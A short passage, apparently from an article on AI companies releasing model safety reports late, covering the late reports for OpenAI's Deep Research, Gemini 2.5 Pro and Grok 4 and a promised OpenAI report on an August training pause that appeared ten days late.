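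Each of the three late reports also coincided with some new pressure. OpenAI published the one for Deep Research when it opened the tool to more subscribers. Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's a week after *Fortune* reported that it was missing, and xAI published Grok 4's on the same day as its overdue framework. Three cases can't prove the explanation, but it accounts for why a late safety document so often stays late, which revenue and competition don't. It also suggests a simple remedy, which is for companies to require the finished report before anyone can launch the model.

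Liu says OpenAI promised a technical report on the lessons of its August pause within the coming weeks, which would make it due by October 13 under the eight-week convention. OpenAI published its account of the new training environment on October 23, the day it announced that training had resumed. If that was the promised report, it came ten days late.
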